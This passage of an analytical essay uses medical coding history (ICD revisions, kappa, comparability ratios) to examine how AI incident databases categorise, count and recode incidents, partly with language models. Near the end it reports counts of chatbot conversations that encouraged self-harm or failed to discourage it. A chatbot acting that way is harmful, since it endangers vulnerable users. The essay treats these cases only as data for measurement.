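Providing a residual option only partly solves this. A newer language model that did use "out of scope" assigned it to just 49% of the incidents that belonged there. Some problems are also too new to appear in any category. The experts ranked the poisoning of an AI agent's long-term memory fourth, but there were almost no incidents of it to count. A database that adds categories only after its residual fills up will be late to cover problems like this, which experts can name in advance.

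### When a small residual share is good news

In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) listed 14 harms from the use of personal data and tested the list on the 36 AIID incidents they found that involved education or employment. Of these, 35 fitted at least one harm. They excluded the other incident because the reports contained too little information. In the ICD's terms, that incident was "unspecified", and none was "other specified".

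This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the 35 incidents were a random sample, the true rate of misfits could be as high as about 8% when none of the 35 is a misfit. Coders could also apply several harms to one incident, which makes it easier to find at least one that fits. They also applied some harms more broadly than defined. The definition of "violation of ethics" is about subjecting people to algorithmic predictions for the benefit of a service provider, but Gajavalli and colleagues also used it for deepfakes at schools. Those deepfakes would have counted as covered anyway, since they also fitted harassment or defamation, but applying a definition too broadly matters more for incidents with only one label.

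The published share of a residual category is the share of records that fit no named category multiplied by the fraction of those records that coders put in the residual, provided that coders never use the residual by mistake. In OWASP's case, 38% of records fit no named category. Coders put none of them in the residual, so the published share was zero. If they had put 49% of them there, it would have been about 19%. MIT's 1.2% for intent could mean that 1.2% of incidents are unclear and the model found them all, or that 24% are unclear and the model found one in 20.

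So a small share is reassuring only if there is reason to think that *r* is high. There is reason to think so for the sectors in CSET's second edition. The coders had both "other" and "unclear" available and used them four times in 268. News reports nearly always make clear which kind of business was involved, and most of the sector names match the UN's standard list of industries, which statisticians have tested for decades. A small share deserves suspicion if the coders had no residual option, if their instructions told them to record missing information as "no", or if one vague category holds a quarter of the records.

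Editors can estimate the number of misfits by rereading a random sample of records from the named categories. For the AIID, rereading 100 records at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. If none were misfits, the true rate would probably be below 3%. If 20 were, the editors would know that their small residual category was hiding problems, and they would have 20 cases to start from.

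## How fine the categories can be

Rereading a sample of records is only useful if a second reader would mostly agree with the first. Readers agree more easily on five broad categories than on 500 narrow ones, so disagreement limits how finely a scheme can divide its cases. Small counts limit this too, because more categories leave fewer cases in each.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of records to which two coders give the same code. It can be misleading when one category dominates, because two people who nearly always answer "deception" will often agree even if they haven't read the reports. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *O* with the agreement *E* expected by chance:

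κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*E* is calculated as if the coders had used each category as often as they actually did but assigned it at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and higher ones as "almost perfect".

Suppose Ana and Ben each code the same 100 incidents:

| | Ben: deception | Ben: accident | Ben: other | Ana's total |
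|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: deception | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Ana: accident | 2 | 24 | 4 | 30 |
| Ana: other | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Ben's total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 24 + 8 = 72 incidents. By chance, both would choose "deception" for 50% × 50% = 25% of incidents, "accident" for 9% and "other" for 4%, so *E* is 38%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.55.

Ana and Ben disagree about 28 incidents, yet their totals are identical. Someone counting deceptions would get 50 from either coder. But an editor looking for new problems in the "other" cases would get 20 from each, with only eight in common. Disagreement is therefore worse for searching than for counting, at least when the errors balance out as they do here.

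Now suppose the editors split "deception" into fake adverts and fraudulent calls, and each coder uses the two equally often. If Ana and Ben choose the same subtype for 30 of the 40 deceptions they agreed on, raw agreement falls to 62% and kappa to 0.49. Splitting a category can't raise raw agreement, because coders who disagreed before will still disagree. It can raise kappa, though, because chance agreement also falls, here from 38% to 25.5%. In this example, kappa rises if Ana and Ben agree on the subtype for at least 35 of the 40. A longer list can therefore have a higher kappa than a shorter one if the new distinctions are clear.

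The correction for chance can be large. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, two coders matched ICD categories to SNOMED CT concepts and judged how well each pair corresponded. Their judgements agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.49. Each coder called more than 85% of the pairs "completely concordant", so they would have agreed on about three quarters of them by chance.

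### What happens when medical coders use more detail

*Comparison of ICD coding between mortality statistics and study-intern retrospective re-coding* compared 406 cause-of-death codes that researchers in Germany had assigned for their own study with the codes for the same deaths in the official statistics. It measured agreement at several levels of detail.

| Level of detail | Matching codes | Share of 406 |
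|---|---|---|
| Full code, with three or four characters | 219 | 54% |
| First three characters | 261 | 64% |
| Group of related diagnoses | 282 | 69% |
| Chapter | 331 | 82% |

Ignoring the fourth character resolved 42 disagreements, and using only chapters resolved another 70. The remaining 75 pairs of codes, or 18%, were in different chapters. A shorter list would therefore have helped with many disagreements, but not with these. Agreement also varied by type of disease, with a kappa of 0.88 for tumours and 0.69 for cardiovascular diseases.

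Even official coders working from the same documents often disagree. Winkler, Ott and Becher (2009), in *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany*, compared two German coding offices, which gave the same three-character code to only 209 of 372 death certificates (56%). Finer categories can reduce agreement even more in general practice, where kappa can fall from nearly 0.7 for ICD chapters to about 0.4 for three-character codes and 0.2 or less for four-character codes.

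A nomenclature gives coders many more ways to disagree. *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, 2007) compared how three professional coding companies coded 319 pairs of questions and answers from 15 studies of rare diseases. The companies could use any SNOMED CT concept or combine several. There was no significant agreement among them, even under a very liberal definition.

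Some of the companies' codes may have been different descriptions of the same thing. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues point out in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts* that SNOMED CT lets coders represent a concept in more than one way. They tested whether software could help find similarities between the three companies' codes. Such software can help when one coder has chosen "arthritis" and another "arthritis of the knee", but not when they have understood the question differently.

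Coders can agree much more often with the same nomenclature if the task is narrower, so the number of concepts isn't the only thing that matters. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, asked two rheumatologists to code diagnoses from letters written in their own hospital speciality. The doctors had 107,465 SNOMED CT concepts to choose from, and they gave exactly the same codes to about three in four of the diagnoses that both coded. They also had written instructions to use a ready-made concept whenever one existed and not to infer diagnoses that the letter didn't mention.

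Residual categories can be harder to code consistently than specific ones. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* (Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues, 2024) describes a list of 105 codes that combines each ICD chapter's unused codes into a single "other" code. Two doctors used the list to code 26,980 lines from Swiss patients' records. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.8 for 69 codes. It was 0.97 for high blood pressure and 0.91 for type 2 diabetes, but 0.74 to 0.88 for the "other" codes among the 30 most common codes. A coder can probably recognise high blood pressure from the words alone, but must rule out every named digestive disease before choosing "other diseases of the digestive system".

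The doctors' raw agreement was above 98% for every code except "no diagnosis", where it was 93%. That code was for lines that were too vague to classify or had no diagnosis, and it covered 56% of the lines. Each of the other codes applied to so few lines that high raw agreement was easy to achieve.

### Agreement on AI incidents

CSET's coders repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures to reduce disagreement. Paeth and colleagues report that this helped but did not eliminate disagreement, partly because the coders had different cultural and personal experiences. They give no kappa, so it is unclear how much the revisions helped. Some disagreement about intangible harm would probably remain under any definition, because coders often can't tell whether such harm occurred or only could have.

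Simon Mylius tried automating the classification of incidents and described the result on the AI Incident Database's blog in April 2025. His classifier calls Claude, Anthropic's language model, twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns labels from MIT's taxonomies. In the second, it rates the severity of each kind of harm, using only structured information about the harms because commentary in the news reports had led to errors. The model also writes a short justification for every decision, so people can find out why a label is wrong.

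Spot-checks suggested that the classifier's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for those that could be measured in numbers. A few differences were much larger, and Mylius traced some of these to thin or inconsistent reports. MIT now says that the classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the figures has not yet been published.

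Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with several people. Their program decides whether an incident matches a narrow question, for example about injuries involving self-driving vehicles. It checks separately whether the incident involves the right subject and the right kind of harm, and answers "true", "false" or "indeterminate". A full match requires "true" for both. Three people checked a sample of incidents for the question on vehicles, and four did so for one on chatbots. The mean kappas were:

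| Question and decision | Between humans | Between model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did better than the humans on full matches but worse on three of the four separate decisions. This may be because its instructions told it to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. Both answers have the same effect on a full match, so disagreements between them don't count there. If so, much of the disagreement was about when to call a record unspecified.

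The results are only a rough check. Mengesha and colleagues ran only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now old, and they ran it once. One person agreed perfectly with the model on the full matches for chatbots, perhaps because that person had seen its answers. Without that pair, the mean falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the human figure.

The highest kappa comes from people who had much better records to work from. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Engineers assigned each failure to one of four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. There was no "other" option. If a failure had several causes, the engineers chose the one that came first in the incident summary. Two raters had already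 refined the rules by trying them on about a fifth of the incidents.

When engineers relabelled 31 randomly chosen incidents, kappa was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. About 60% of all failures were in the software that runs the model, so this corresponds to roughly two disagreements in 31. Two more disagreements would have lowered kappa to about 0.78. The engineers could also consult internal logs and post-mortem reports, which the AIID's coders almost never have.

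*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in British companies' annual reports, and compared its labels with one person's on 474 passages. A passage could have several labels, so the paper measured overlap as the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose. If the person chose "cybersecurity" and the model chose that and two others, the overlap would be one third. The mean overlap was 0.73 for broad types of mention, such as "risk" or "adoption", but 0.33 for ten categories of risk.

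Finer categories may not explain the low overlap, because overlap was also low, at 0.41, for the way companies used AI, which had only three types. The six broad types had higher overlap than these three. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the low overlap, especially for risks, to the model finding valid labels that the person had missed, but they had no second person's labels for comparison.

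None of this shows how much agreement an incident database would lose by going from four categories to 24 or 500. The studies used different records, coders and measures. Some compared people with each other and others compared people with a model. A kappa of 0.89 and an overlap of 0.33 are on different scales. In medicine, *Systematic review of statistics on causes of deaths in hospitals* similarly warns that error rates are not directly comparable between studies that used different lists of causes.

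A fair test would follow the German study. Several people would code the same 200 incidents using one detailed list, in which every code belongs to a broader group. Researchers could then use those codings to calculate agreement on the full codes and on the groups, so that only the level of detail would differ.

### Too few cases in each category

Even with perfect agreement, small counts would still be a problem. A count of *n* independent incidents is typically off by about √*n*, so its relative error is about 1/√*n*. When *N* incidents are spread evenly over *k* categories, the relative error of each count is about √(*k*/*N*), so quadrupling the number of categories doubles the relative error.

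Mengesha and colleagues worked with a copy of the AIID containing 1,405 incidents. Spreading these evenly over lists of different lengths gives:

| Categories | Example of a list this long | Incidents per category | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The OECD's harms | 351 | 5% |
| 24 | MIT's subdomains in a recent version | 59 | 13% |
| 66 | HARM66+ | 21 | 22% |
| 500 | A small nomenclature | 3 | 60% |

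Real categories are uneven, so a few would have smaller errors and most would have larger ones. The table also covers the database's whole history, while people usually want to compare years. At its mid-2026 rate, the AIID adds about 590 incidents a year, an average of about 25 for each of 24 categories. The typical error of the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum. A category with 25 incidents one year would need about 42 the next for the rise to exceed twice its typical error. With 500 categories, the average would be just over one incident per category a year.

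Mengesha and colleagues' program found 13 incidents of investment scams using deepfakes in the United States in 2024 and 21 in 2025. That is a 62% rise, but the difference of eight has a typical error of √34, or about six, so it could easily be due to chance. Incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from two to 12, but only six of the 12 were about individual people. The others were safety tests or reports that combined many cases. Counting only individual cases, the rise is from two to six, which is also weak evidence.

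The program's general rule is to draw no conclusion if either period has fewer than three full matches. If editors applied that rule to a list of 500 codes, they couldn't draw conclusions about yearly trends for most of the codes.

Supporters of a nomenclature would combine the fine codes into broader groups before publishing. If each fine code belongs to only one of 24 groups, this gives the same 13% error as coding with 24 categories from the start. Combining codes also removes any disagreement over which code within a group applies. Small counts therefore justify publishing short tables but not storing only broad codes.

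### Does cheap automated coding make short lists unnecessary?

Long lists used to be laborious because people had to learn them and search them for every record. A language model can now do that work. Classifying all 1,828 incidents in the AIID with Mylius's method would take 3,656 calls to a model, compared with about eight weeks of work for one person. The editors could also reclassify the incidents whenever the list changed.

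Automation doesn't remove disagreement about what the categories mean. When Jaworski and Sutton let a model invent its own labels for 96 passages about AI risks, it produced 107 different labels. The researchers then merged these by hand into broad themes, all of which their list of ten already covered. Building a nomenclature this way produces plenty of detail with little effort, but also many near-duplicates.

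A model also can't recover facts that are missing from the record. *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* reports that a model's choice of provisional cause of death matched the official statistics in 95% of cases. For the final cause, which officials revise using other administrative data, it matched in only 63%. The model probably applied the rules well but lacked the information behind many of the revisions. Similarly, a better model couldn't determine why the bus in Toyooka hit the wall, because the reason isn't in the record.

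A model's errors also may not balance out as Ana's and Ben's did. In Jaworski and Sutton's test, the model found 97% of the passages about companies adopting AI, but only 57% of the passages it labelled "adoption" belonged in that category. It would therefore have counted about 250 such passages when the true number was 147.

Rare categories are especially prone to false alarms. The same model labelled 40 passages as describing actual harm, and all 40 labels were wrong. Jaworski and Sutton then checked every passage with that label in their full collection of 9,821 reports and found only seven reports that disclosed a harm.

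On a list of 500 codes, most codes apply to few incidents. Suppose a program checks each of 1,405 incidents against every code separately and wrongly answers "yes" 0.5% of the time. Each code would get about seven wrong incidents in addition to its three correct ones. With 24 codes, the same error rate would add seven wrong incidents to 59 correct ones, which is tolerable. The long list would contain about 3,500 wrong labels in total that someone would have to find.

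Automated coding does not increase the number of incidents, so it does not solve the problem of small counts. Automated collection could help, since the OECD's 17,000 entries spread over 500 categories would average 34 each, with an error of 17%. But many of those entries are not separate events. The OECD's monitor groups articles in a four-day window, so later coverage can appear as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general reports.

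Because coding takes little effort, databases have less reason to store only a short list of categories, but they still have reason to publish one. A database could give each incident a fine code and publish a separate count only for codes with at least 25 incidents, which keeps the typical error to 20% or less. The remaining incidents would go into the "other specified" line for their group. Readers would need to know that this line included both kinds of incident that have no code and kinds with too few cases to show, because only those without a code would be a reason to revise the list.

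## Keeping counts comparable when the list changes

Revising a list changes the counts even if the same things keep happening. Cimino complained that "other" shrinks whenever an editor adds a code, but a new code often takes cases from its named neighbours too, which is harder to notice. Suppose the editors of a small database add the category "impersonation" at the start of 2026 and also recode the incidents of 2025 under the new list:

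| Category | 2025, old list | 2025, new list | 2026, new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 | 45 | 54 |
| Accident | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Impersonation | no code | 45 | 66 |
| Other | 60 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 240 |

Under the new definition, fraud rose by 20% between 2025 and 2026, from 45 cases to 54. The count published for 2025 was 60, but a quarter of those cases now count as impersonation, so a reader who compares the published counts will conclude that fraud fell by 10%. "Other" also rose by 20% under the new definition, though its published counts show a 40% fall. Most readers would be suspicious of a sudden drop in "other" after a revision, but few would question a drop in fraud, whose name didn't change.

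### How the ICD schedules its changes

Any list that changes will have such breaks, but its maintainers can decide when they happen. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2007), the plan was to revise the ICD fully every ten years and make small updates every year. In practice, revisions have been rarer. American statisticians coded deaths under the ninth revision for 20 years, from 1979 to 1998. WHO dates the first updates between revisions to 1996. Its *List of Official ICD-10 Updates* gives the date each change takes effect, so an analyst who sees a sudden jump can check whether the code changed that year.

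The ICD-11 follows a different schedule. Stanfill (2023), who sits on two of the expert groups in WHO's classification network, describes minor updates every year and major ones every five years. Changes that would shift the statistics, such as new categories, have to wait for a major update. Nobody is planning an ICD-12. Anyone can register and propose a change, and experts then check whether it is scientifically and statistically valid and whether it has a real use. By late 2023 they had processed 17,300 proposals.

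Making major changes only every five years gives statisticians comparable figures between updates and a known date for each break. But a disease that appears just after a major update could wait nearly five years for its own category. Countries also switch to a new revision at different times. WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* sets no penalty for countries that switch late, though it warns that delays may make international data harder to compare.

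### Codes held in reserve

Some diseases need a code in less than five years, so WHO keeps spare codes for emergencies. According to a note in the NHS's *Chapter XXII*, WHO can provisionally assign codes U00 to U49 to new diseases of uncertain cause. Hospital software often can't accept a new code at short notice, so it already includes the U07 codes before WHO assigns them a meaning. Coders can then use one as soon as WHO announces what it stands for.

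WHO assigned U07.0 to vaping-related disorder on 24 September 2019, about two months after health officials in Wisconsin reported a cluster of lung injuries. Socialstyrelsen's *Kodning av hälsotillstånd relaterade till elektroniska cigaretter* (2019), a notice from Sweden's health and welfare board, explains the decision. WHO wanted countries to be able to track cases "until more detail is known", and the existing ICD-10 codes for external causes were not specific enough for this. Because doctors did not yet know which substance caused the damage, how it did so or whether it affected other organs, WHO chose the vague word "disorder" and left the lungs out of the title. Sweden began using the new code on 2 October.

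COVID-19 received its own code, U07.1, at the end of January 2020, about a month after the first reports from Wuhan. In the United States, AIDS had no death codes of its own until more than five years after the first reports of the disease.

Adding an emergency code doesn't change earlier records. Records of patients who fell ill from vaping in August 2019 keep the codes hospitals assigned at the time, so a graph of U07.0 cases begins abruptly that autumn. The AIID hardly needs spare codes, because its editors control one website and can add a category whenever they like. Spare codes would be more useful on the OECD's reporting form if many governments adopt it, because without them, each government would have to change its software before it could record a new kind of harm.

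### Coding the same deaths twice

Statisticians measure the size of a break by bridge coding, which means coding the same records under both the old list and the new one. The comparability ratio for a cause is the number of records assigned to it under the new list divided by the number under the old list:

*C* = *D*(new) / *D*(old)

In the invented database, *C* is 45/60 = 0.75 for fraud, 0.5 for "other" and 1 for accidents. Multiplying an old count by *C* gives an estimate of what it would have been under the new list. If the database recorded 40 frauds in 2024, the estimate is 30. Impersonation has no ratio, because there is no old count to divide by. To find out how common it was in 2024, the editors would have to go back to the records.

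The United States moved from the ICD-9 to the ICD-10 with the deaths of 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took about 1.85 million deaths from 1996, or 80% of that year's total, and compared their codes under both revisions. Some of the results were:

| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.698 |
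| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.554 |
| All other diseases | 122,107 | 109,853 | 0.900 |
| Syphilis | 33 | 21 | 0.636 |

These estimates were preliminary. The final ratios in CDC's *Comparability ratio* are 0.697 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.581 for Alzheimer's disease.

Pneumonia lost deaths because a coding rule was applied more widely, not because a new category was added. Many people dying of something else, such as a stroke, get pneumonia at the end. Both ICD-9 and ICD-10 told coders to choose the other condition if it had obviously led to the pneumonia, but ICD-10 applied this rule to many more conditions. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia went from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio gives 64,144, so the real fall was 0.7%.

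A similar break could occur in an incident database even if its categories stay the same. If coders record one harm per incident and the editors replace the rule "choose the harm mentioned first" with "choose the most severe harm", many counts will change. The editors should therefore date and publish changes to the coding rules as well as to the list.

Most of the increase in deaths attributed to Alzheimer's disease came from a residual category. Under the ICD-9, coders needed a definite diagnosis to record Alzheimer's, and they coded phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia. Under the ICD-10, they count any mention of Alzheimer's. About 95% of the additional deaths had previously been coded as presenile dementia, which the standard American table of 113 causes included in "all other diseases". The change moved about 10,000 deaths out of that residual, which probably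 explains most of its 10% fall. Alzheimer's disease rose from outside the ten leading causes of death to eighth place.

A new residual category can also take cases from the named categories. The ICD-10 introduced a code for "other specified chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", and coders now use it when a death certificate mentions both that disease and bronchitis. As a result, the number of deaths attributed to chronic and unspecified bronchitis fell from 2,320 to 913.

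### When a ratio misleads

A comparability ratio applies to the year in which statisticians measured it, and it can change afterward. Between 1996 and 1998, doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on a growing number of death certificates. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease had risen to at least 1.69 by 1998. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 22,725 Alzheimer's deaths of 1998 gives about 35,300 deaths, roughly 3,000 fewer than a ratio of 1.69 would give.

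This is a serious problem for AI incidents, because what people do with AI can change greatly in two years. In the invented database, a quarter of the 2025 cases in the old fraud category were impersonations. If cheap voice cloning became available only that year, the share in 2022 may have been close to zero, and multiplying the 2022 count by 0.75 would remove cases that belong under fraud.

Small counts also make the ratio imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for pneumonia and influenza runs from 0.695 to 0.702, but for syphilis, with 33 deaths, it runs from 0.40 to 0.87. Many categories in an AI incident database would have counts closer to the one for syphilis.

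Even a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't prove that a category stayed the same, since ten cases may have left it while ten others joined. This matters little for a yearly total but a lot to a researcher studying the individual cases. CDC also warns against applying the national ratios to particular age groups or to one sex, because their mix of causes may differ.

### What happened when AI taxonomies changed

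CSET did not publish comparability ratios when it replaced the first edition of its taxonomy. According to the AI Incident Database, coders using the first edition found psychological harm, or a near miss, in 18 of about 100 incidents. The second edition has no label for psychological harm, so anyone who joined the two sets of figures would see it fall from about 18% to zero. Labelling the first 100 incidents under both editions would have taken little work and would also have shown how the other categories had changed.

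In April 2025, the classifier in MIT's tracker of AI incidents rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, according to the AI Incident Database at the time, and MIT now lists 13. The classifier rates each kind separately, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*. Adding psychological harm therefore does not lower the count for financial loss, whereas it would in a list that allows only one code per incident.

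But one of the tracker's charts shows each incident's highest rating in any category. Suppose a chatbot makes a user severely depressed and does no other damage. With the ten original categories, the incident's highest rating might be 1. Adding psychological harm to the list might raise it to 4, which would increase the number of severe incidents by one. A summary figure like this needs a bridge between versions of the list even when the counts for individual categories don't.

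MIT's domain taxonomy has no "other" category, so most of the cases in its 24th subdomain probably come from neighbouring named subdomains, as when cases move from fraud to "impersonation".

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) show how much a list can leave out. They started from an MIT taxonomy of measures that reduce AI risks, whose 23 subcategories came from published frameworks rather than real events. They then used news articles to find out what companies, courts and governments had done after AI incidents, and added nine subcategories, including court action, restrictions on a system's features, and denial. A language model assigned 23,994 labels to the measures in 6,893 articles, and 9,629 of the labels, or 40%, belonged to the new subcategories. The paper calls this a 67% expansion because it divides the 9,629 new labels by the 14,365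 in the old subcategories.

The 40% is not a residual share, because the old list had no "other" and the study did not report how the model would have labelled the same articles with only the 23 original subcategories. The model might have left a lawsuit unlabelled or put it under "risk management". It could also give each article up to five labels, so a new label may have replaced an old one or been added to it. Running the model again with the old list would have shown which happened and produced a comparability ratio for each of the 23.

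Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy from before the transformer would now put most incidents in "other", but they give no count to support this. The warning can be roughly checked against MIT's tracker, where systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. A list of AI applications from 2015 might well have had no heading for these systems, and chatbots would push the share without a heading above half. The warning is therefore plausible for a list of narrow technologies.

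A broader list would have had room for new systems, but its labels would have revealed almost nothing about them. The most common technology tag in CSET's first edition, "machine learning", covers transformers as well as most of what came before them. Lists of harms probably age more slowly than lists of technologies, since harms such as impersonating doctors to sell remedies existed long before AI.

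### Recoding the archive with a language model

Some recoding in the ICD-11 needs no judgement. If a hospital has stored the permanent identifier for enteroaggregative *E. coli* along with the code 1A03.Y, and WHO later gives that infection its own code, software can move the old cases to the new code.

AI incidents have no such identifiers, but a language model can reclassify them from the reports. Recoding the whole AIID after every revision would be better than using ratios. Every year would be counted under the new list, so the editors wouldn't have to apply a ratio measured in 2025 to counts from 2022, and new categories would have counts for earlier years. The editors could also revise the list every year instead of every five years. MIT reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to lack of capability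 or robustness fell. If the same version of the classifier labelled incidents from every year, a change in the list can't explain these trends.

Old reports can be recoded only if they contain the information the new category requires. Popchanovska and colleagues found no information about countermeasures in about 2,800 of their 9,705 articles, or 29%. The American bridge study had much more complete records, but Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* reports that 21,290 of 2,318,212 deaths (0.9%) had no usable ICD-10 code. The original input files had disappeared, or nobody had updated them when a later investigation changed the cause of death. The statisticians kept these deaths in the file and flagged them so that users could check whether they differed from the rest. MIT's classifier similarly produces a confidence rating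 based on whether the reports contain enough information.

Missing details can also create a false trend. Suppose 100 incidents a year cause psychological harm, but journalists mention it in 20% of them in 2018 and 60% in 2026 because public interest in the subject has grown. Even a model that recodes both years perfectly will find 20 cases in 2018 and 60 in 2026, so the count triples although the harm hasn't changed. Publishing the share of "unspecified" incidents for each year would at least warn readers, provided that coders don't record "no harm" when reports simply don't mention it.

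Counts can also shift when the coder changes. In April 2025 the classifier used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", according to the AI Incident Database, so its labels could shift whenever Anthropic released a new version. Popchanovska and colleagues found that the share of labels in each category varied by only 1–3% when they changed the instructions, but they used the same model throughout. In the American death statistics, errors in the new coding program assigned some deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis to the codes for their after-effects, which lowered both ratios until statisticians corrected the program.

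If the editors use a new model only for new incidents, differences in how the two models label will look like changes in the incidents themselves. Relabeling the whole archive with the new model avoids this but alters figures that people have already cited, so the database should keep the old labels and record which versions of the list and the model produced each label. A newer model's training data may also include how a 2021 court case ended, and the model may then label the incident using facts that are not in the reports.

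Bridge coding also works when the model that classifies incidents changes. Before switching, the editors could run both models on the same year of incidents with the same list. If the old model labels 60 incidents as psychological harm and the new one labels 90, the ratio is 1.5, and the switch alone could account for a 50% rise in the next edition. This comparison doesn't show which model is right, so the editors would also need a few hundred incidents that people have coded carefully, and every new model would have to label those before it was used.

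## How incident data differ from disease data

A death is easy to count even when its cause is unclear, because it happens to one person at one time. In most rich countries, nearly every death is recorded on a death certificate. An AI incident may go on for years and may have thousands of victims or no identifiable ones. Most incidents in databases are there only because a journalist wrote about them. These differences could make the ICD a poor model for AI incident taxonomies, although some of them make residual categories more useful.

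### What counts as one case

Paeth and colleagues group the AIID editors' difficulties into four kinds. An incident may have no clear start or end. One system may cause the same kind of harm many times. A harm may affect society as a whole without visibly injuring anyone in particular. The editors may also lack important facts, sometimes because nobody can find them out.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is hard to date because it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It harmed society, and the government resigned over it, but it also had identifiable victims. The false accusations of fraud caused families severe financial hardship, and many children went into foster care. The AIID has one entry for the whole affair, Incident 101. Its editors could have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident, but with thousands of families affected, this scandal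 would then have accounted for most of the entries in the database.

Epidemiologists face a similar choice between counting an outbreak once and counting each patient. The ICD avoids it by classifying the conditions of individual patients. Incident databases mix entries about single cases with entries that cover many, which makes their percentages hard to interpret. The program that Mengesha and colleagues built matched 12 AIID entries from 2025 to its question about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The estimates totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, nearly all from two entries. One reported a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other was about chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

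If a coder put those two entries in a residual category and the other ten in named ones, the residual share would be 17% of entries but almost 100% of conversations. If the coder did the reverse, it would be 83% of entries and close to 0% of conversations. Database maintainers therefore have to state which unit they use for the residual share. Entries are probably the better default, because estimates of the number of victims can be very uncertain, and in this example the upper estimate is eleven times the lower one.

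In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a compromise for systems that repeat the same mistake. A "variant" is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. Its number is added to the original incident's, so AIID:101.7 could be the seventh family in the Dutch case. Coders could classify Incident 101 once and let the variants inherit its labels. This would work well for counting causes but less well for counting harms, since one family may have lost its savings and another custody of a child.

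Variants don't help when there is no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, although the effect on political debate may be serious. Similarly, a doctor filling in a death certificate can rarely attribute one person's heart attack to air pollution, so researchers estimate such deaths by comparing populations. Harms to society are common enough to deserve their own heading in an incident database, and putting them under "other" would hide a kind of harm that the editors already know about.

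The difference in units barely changes the case for residual categories, because a harm with no category of its own needs a place in the list whether it happened once or ten thousand times.

### What the news leaves out

If nearly every death has a certificate and a census gives the size of the population, statisticians can calculate a death rate. For AI incidents, the number of entries depends on three quantities, and databases record none of them:

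entries = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is how often people use the AI system in a way that could cause the harm. The harm rate is how often such use does cause it, and the reporting rate is the number of database entries per case of harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and the harm rate for Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicidal or self-harm thoughts or failed to discourage them.

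| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The number of entries rose sixfold while the average conversation became safer. Exposure tripled, the harm rate fell by nearly half, and the number of entries per million harmful conversations rose 3.6-fold, from 0.8 to 3 (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). Someone who looked only at the AIID could easily conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

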